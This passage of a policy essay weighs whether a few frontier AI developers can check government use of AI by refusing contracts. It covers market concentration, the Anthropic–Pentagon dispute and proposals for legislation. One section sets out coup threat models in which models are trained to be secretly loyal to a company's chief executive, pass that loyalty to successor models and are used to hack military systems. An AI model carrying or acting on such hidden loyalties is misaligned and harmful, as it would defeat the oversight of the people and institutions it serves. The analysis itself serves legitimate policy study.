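The gap could grow if the best models sped up their own developers' research. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published relevant data on the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

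*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

AI-assisted research is one possible cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests another, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. This explanation fits the data well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so part of the sevenfold figure reflects how slow the earlier period was. It also reports a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and says that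 OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

If gw is right, the acceleration is weak evidence of whether leads will grow, because a company recovering from a setback may only be catching up. On the comment page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist finds a similar pattern in the ECI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration let it catch up with OpenAI, so the gap between the companies narrowed after two accelerations that might have looked like a runaway lead.

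Automated research could still widen leads if its results stayed secret. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models. They also pass on a suggestion that automated researchers would be well suited to data work because they could try one dataset after another. If a leader's AI found better data and the leader kept it private, the leader would have an advantage that followers could not get from public datasets like those in these experiments.

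A developer's lead will grow only if its AI helps its research more than its rivals' AI helps theirs. Suppose a five-point lead on the ECI makes the leader's research 10 per cent faster. With progress at 14 points a year, the lead would grow by 1.4 points in a year, much less than a rival can gain with one release. If the lead made research 50 per cent faster, it would grow by seven points a year, and rivals would find it hard to catch up.

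Faster progress means the government loses more capability when a refusal forces it to switch to a follower, even if every developer speeds up equally. A follower four months behind trails by 4.7 points when the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and by 9.3 points when it rises by 28. In both cases, the government waits only four months for the follower to match the model it lost.

Leaders may also slow down on purpose. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits on pretraining loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. If only the leaders observed such a limit, followers would have time to catch up, so a safety measure could also increase the number of suppliers a government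 can turn to.

### Signs of which way the market is moving

| What to watch | Sign of fewer developers | Sign of more | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of staying at the frontier, compared with sales | Costs grow faster | Sales grow at least as fast | Both have roughly tripled each year |
| Time for an open model to match a new leader | Gets longer | Gets shorter | 8.5 months in 2024–25, then 5 to 6 |
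| Companies that set a capability record within a year | One | Four or more | Two in the year to March 2026 |
| Followers' success on a government's own tasks | Stays below the standard | Reaches it | Not public |

The number of companies setting records is easy to check and gives an early warning that the field is narrowing. Of the nine record-setting models that Epoch AI lists between March 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI built seven and Google two. Anthropic took the record in June. Fewer companies therefore lead than the four usually described as the frontier, and a company that never leads may eventually struggle to raise the money to keep trying. The clearest sign of narrowing would be a leading developer deciding to stop training its own models.

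On present evidence, the most likely outcome is two to four developers at the frontier and a larger group three to six months behind. If all the leaders refused a government, their refusal could constrain it for as long as the intended use needed a frontier model. For a fixed task, the constraint would last only until a developer in the second group was willing to help and had a model good enough for the task. After that, the leaders could not restore the constraint by increasing their lead.

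If the number of frontier developers shrinks, the effect on the government depends heavily on which company leaves. With the refusal probabilities used earlier (80 per cent each for OpenAI and Google, 5 per cent for xAI), the chance that all three refuse is about 3 per cent. If xAI left, the chance that both remaining companies refused would be 64 per cent. If OpenAI left instead, that chance would be 4 per cent, so the market would be more concentrated but the government would be hardly more constrained.

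More developers would help some governments much more than others. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. Ten new American developers would give the Pentagon ten more possible suppliers, but a single export order from Washington could cut off a European ministry from all of them.

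## Weighing corporate power against state power

A company's refusal constrains a government most when very few companies develop frontier AI, but those companies would then be powerful in other ways too. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who should decide how a government uses AI and what else those companies could do with their power.

### Why some people want companies to be able to refuse

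During the dispute with the Pentagon, Dario Amodei said that Congress should set the limits on military AI. He justified refusing in the meantime by saying that "Congress doesn't move fast", according to Compact, and that Anthropic could judge what its models do reliably and where the law had fallen behind the technology.

Officials and soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research group Forethought, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. If AI takes over such people's work, its developer may be one of the few parties left who could refuse. But Forethought thinks companies are badly placed to police governments, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data on how the customer uses a model.

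In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Wiblin (2026) argues that democracy requires voters to choose their leaders and those leaders to decide on national security, but leaves everyone the ordinary freedom not to supply whatever the government demands on its terms. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll shows support for limits, but it is weaker evidence that people want company executives to choose them.

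Wiblin makes a good case that a developer should have the right to refuse to supply the government, but not that its refusal should be decisive. A developer that refuses is only staying out of something it objects to if the government can buy elsewhere, but otherwise it decides the matter for the whole country. A refusal therefore becomes less like a person turning down a job as it becomes a more effective check on the government.

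### Why others prefer the elected government

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" His strongest point, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, is that simple bans need constant interpretation. If a company allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide whether that covers an aircraft carrier off the coast of a country that considers its presence hostile. Under a company's contract, unelected people would help decide.

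The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* argues, on broader grounds of legitimacy, that even an oligopoly in advanced AI would concentrate too much power. Its reason is that a democratic state exists to serve all its people and answers to them, while a company competes for customers and profits. The article quotes Sam Altman as saying that it might be better if the government built the most advanced AI itself.

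Ben Thompson of Stratechery makes a harsher argument that does not depend on democracy. Amodei had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replies that if AI is that powerful, a developer that keeps the final say over its use is building a rival to the US military, and no government will tolerate one. In his view, the developer must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive.

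Wiblin answers that a government's behaviour can be predictable without being acceptable. He also argues that a government worried about private power would have dealt with the whole industry, but this one punished a single company over a contract. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel adds that Washington could have bought from Anthropic's competitors. But he concedes that if only one developer could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead might let it take over the world, it would be unacceptable for that developer to be a private company.

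Patel and Thompson therefore disagree largely about how many leading developers there will be. Patel's concession is awkward for anyone who hopes that a scarcity of developers will let companies restrain governments, because a refusal would be most effective in the one case where he would no longer accept private control.

Elections, too, are a limited check, because voters cannot punish what they do not know about. Patel recalls that the NSA once interpreted a power to collect records "relevant" to an investigation as covering every phone record in America, and ran the resulting programme in secret for years. A company negotiating a classified contract may learn more about such plans than voters do, but agreeing terms privately can also keep voters uninformed. Gantt (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* that if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's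 bans, the public would have learned less about the administration's approach to military AI.

### The case for trusting neither

In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the public should rely on neither. They think no "corporate hero" can reliably prevent surveillance or automated war. They want the public to get Congress to forbid any military use it finds unacceptable, and to strengthen procurement law if it dislikes the government bullying suppliers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, also objects that officials and companies are setting the rules through ad hoc negotiation. Lawfare calls this "regulation by contract", which is flexible but inadequate.

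Strover wants democratic publics to set the terms and sees promise in the public AI models that Canada and Switzerland are trying out. Such models could give citizens an alternative to private companies, but they would do less to restrain the state, because a state-owned supplier is unlikely to refuse the government.

Amodei's argument that Congress is too slow is the obvious reply to all of them. Gantt answers it with the history of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A Senate committee exposed widespread domestic spying by the CIA and FBI in the 1970s, the public reacted, and Congress passed the act in 1978. Gantt thinks an illusion of protection is more dangerous than a visible lack of it. But this history also supports Amodei, because the spying went on for years before anyone exposed it, and a refusal could have protected people during that time.

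Anthropic's refusal seems to have helped advance legislation in 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June, a few months after the company's public defeat, and Forethought credits the dispute with putting autonomous weapons and surveillance on Congress's agenda. Gantt's worry applies better to restrictions that a government accepts quietly, which may do less to advance legislation than a public refusal that fails.

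### When the developer is the danger

A developer powerful enough to restrain a government might also be able to replace it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a very small group could take over a country, even an established democracy, using AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

Coups have always needed willing soldiers. A head of state could remove that need by replacing soldiers with machines built to obey one person. The chief executive of a leading developer could instead train its models to be secretly loyal to that executive and to pass that loyalty on to each new generation, until the military installed them. A few people with sole access to the best models could also use them to hack the military's machines or build weapons in secret. They might not need a large force, since a few battalions have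 been enough for past coups when other troops stayed out.

Forethought says all this would require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. The danger is greatest when one developer is well ahead, because outsiders with weaker models would struggle to detect a hidden loyalty. Recent leads at the frontier have lasted weeks or months, but the blog Planned Obsolescence warns that a lead of a few months could become an overwhelming advantage if AI greatly accelerates AI research.

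Forethought therefore advises governments to work with several independent developers on military AI, so that no single developer could subvert enough systems to stage a coup. Having several weapons manufacturers is not enough if they all use the same developer's AI to design their products.

This advice protects the state from its suppliers, but it also weakens each supplier's refusal. If four developers' models are running on a military network and one developer forbids a use, the military can give the work to another model the same day. The Pentagon's decision to add models has the same effect on refusals, even though it was not made out of fear of a coup.

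Forethought also wants contracts to give developers real bargaining power, including a veto over particularly dangerous deployments. This aim conflicts with buying from several developers if their models are interchangeable, because each developer can veto only the use of its own model. The two aims are compatible if the government needs several models to approve the same order. Forethought similarly suggests that rival developers' systems could monitor one another where the stakes are high.

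Suppose four models each have an even chance of recognising and refusing an unlawful order, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can carry out the order, it fails only when all four refuse, which happens 6 per cent of the time. If all four must approve it, at least one refuses 94 per cent of the time. When all must approve, adding developers strengthens the check but also increases false alarms. If each model wrongly blocks 2 per cent of lawful orders, the four together block about 8 per cent. An army could hardly accept that rate in battle, but it might be tolerable for approving a new surveillance programme.

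### One Western project or several

Some people want the West to merge its projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having a single merged project with keeping several.

Rival developers have the expertise to spot one another's misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their models, which gives the rest of society access to powerful AI. A single project would face neither pressure. It would probably also be closer to the US government, since a president can give one project far more attention than each of several.

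The founders of a single project could write rules to make up for this, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models or barring it from political lobbying. But Forethought notes that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a project that had become very powerful could drop them more easily.

Merging would give Western developers less reason to neglect safety in order to beat one another. It might also make a model harder to steal, although thieves would have more reason to try. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought is very uncertain about this, and thinks designing either arrangement well matters more than which one is chosen.

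A scarcity of suppliers gives a developer power over a government only while the developer can make its own decisions, and extreme concentration makes it more likely that the government will take over those decisions. A single project would be the government's only Western supplier, but if the project is closely tied to the government, there may be no independent company left to refuse.

### Whether a middle number would work

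Patel doubts that any number of developers solves the problem. A government can coerce three leading companies more easily than many, but with many it can ignore those that refuse. The table compares four markets, assuming that the developers are about equally good and can all already supply the government.

| Developers | Does a lone refusal bind? | Can the government coerce all of them? | Can one dominate? | Can shared rules substitute for scarcity? |
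|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, unless the government coerces it | Yes, and it has a strong motive | Yes | There is nobody to share them with, so only law can |
| 2 | Only if the other refuses too | Yes, but it needs only one | Yes, if one pulls well ahead | Yes, until either company drops them |
| 4 | Only if three others refuse too | Perhaps, but it needs only one | Less easily | Only if the least reluctant company keeps to them |
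| 8 | Only if seven others refuse too | With difficulty, but it needs only one | Least easily | Hardly, unless they are law |

Two developers are the most plausible compromise, since two are more likely to refuse together than four. But the government can defeat a joint refusal by winning over either company, and with only two it can threaten both. With four developers, it is harder for any one of them to dominate, but the check on the government is weaker. For every number of developers in the table, a company that could bind the government by refusing alone would also be dangerous.

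The number of developers also matters less than the gap between them. If one of four is far ahead, the market resembles a monopoly for work that only the best model can do, and a market of four for everything else. The number is also hard to control. Planned Obsolescence says it would be difficult to keep several companies equally advanced, and that a closer race would leave them less time to make their models safe. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* suggests that the number of frontier companies could grow rapidly if developers came to rely less on expensive training and more on computing power used while a model is answering.

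If two to four developers all refuse, they can delay a government by some months, until a follower catches up. A court can act in that time, as Judge Lin did for Anthropic, but Congress usually needs longer to write a new law.

### Limits that do not depend on scarcity

A statute can forbid a use whichever company supplies the model, and even if the government runs an open-weight model itself. That coverage will matter more as open-weight models get cheaper. Patel estimates that an open model could examine a frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year, and that the cost will fall tenfold each year. At that rate it would cost about $30 million a year after three years, and it would make little difference if every frontier developer refused.

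Writing a law that works is difficult. Just Security finds that nearly all the Senate bills require some form of human control over lethal force, but none fully defines meaningful control. If an operator has to approve hundreds of targets in a short time, a legal requirement for human approval may change very little. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban certain uses outright, which reduces that problem but requires Congress to know in advance what to ban.

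*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a way around this. Congress would prohibit AI by default in the functions most open to abuse, such as domestic intelligence and criminal prosecution. To use a system there, the president would have to submit a detailed plan, including the system's safeguards and who could operate it, and Congress would vote on that system.

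The main objection is that a deadlocked Congress might approve nothing and deprive the government of useful tools. O'Keefe replies that automating the executive branch without closer oversight would be disastrous, and suggests giving Congress its own office of AI experts. At present, the executive does as it likes when Congress cannot agree, but under O'Keefe's rule the prohibition would stay in place. Congress would still have to overcome deadlock once to pass the rule, and Forethought recommends using the defence and intelligence bills that have to pass every year.

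Patel has a different worry about legislation, that a government could use vague powers over "catastrophic risk" to punish developers that defy it. This is a good reason to be careful with laws that let officials control AI companies, but it does not apply to laws that restrict officials' own use of AI, which Patel supports.

Developers could also set limits for the whole industry. An OpenAI researcher argues in a personal post, Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), that developers should treat AI-enabled surveillance and other threats to democracy like bioweapons, by testing for the danger and reporting on it. But any company that ignores the standard can take the contract, and antitrust law may stop the others from agreeing on terms. Forethought proposes organising researchers to pledge individually not to work on certain uses. This avoids the antitrust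 problem, and researchers' high salaries suggest that employers would have to listen. However, staff pressure moved Google in 2018 but failed in 2026, and it will weaken further if AI takes over the researchers' work.

A third approach is to train models to refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious soldier would. Patel points to the East German border guards who did not shoot when the Berlin Wall fell, and to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. An army of perfectly obedient machines would not exercise this kind of judgment.

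But a model may not be able to tell that an order is unlawful. Windows on Theory describes a hypothetical tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders choose people to audit because of their politics. Each audit might look ordinary to the model doing it, which would know only its own task, whereas a human auditor could read the news and work out what was going on. Forethought proposes logging how people use the models and reviewing the logs for patterns across many sessions. This could reveal that the agency was auditing mostly opponents of the government, if someone outside the agency could see the logs.

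Even a model that understands the law perfectly could help officials exploit loopholes in it, because doing so is legal. O'Keefe therefore wants Congress to assess a system's character as well as its obedience to rules, much as the Senate questions a nominee for high office.

Someone also has to decide which orders a model should refuse. Patel would let companies give their models different values and let customers choose among them. That could work well for the public, but a government that wanted obedience would choose the most obedient model. A developer that trains its model to refuse also takes a legal risk, since the D.C. Circuit has held that such training can justify excluding a supplier. Congress could solve both problems by requiring every model the government buys to refuse the same unlawful orders.
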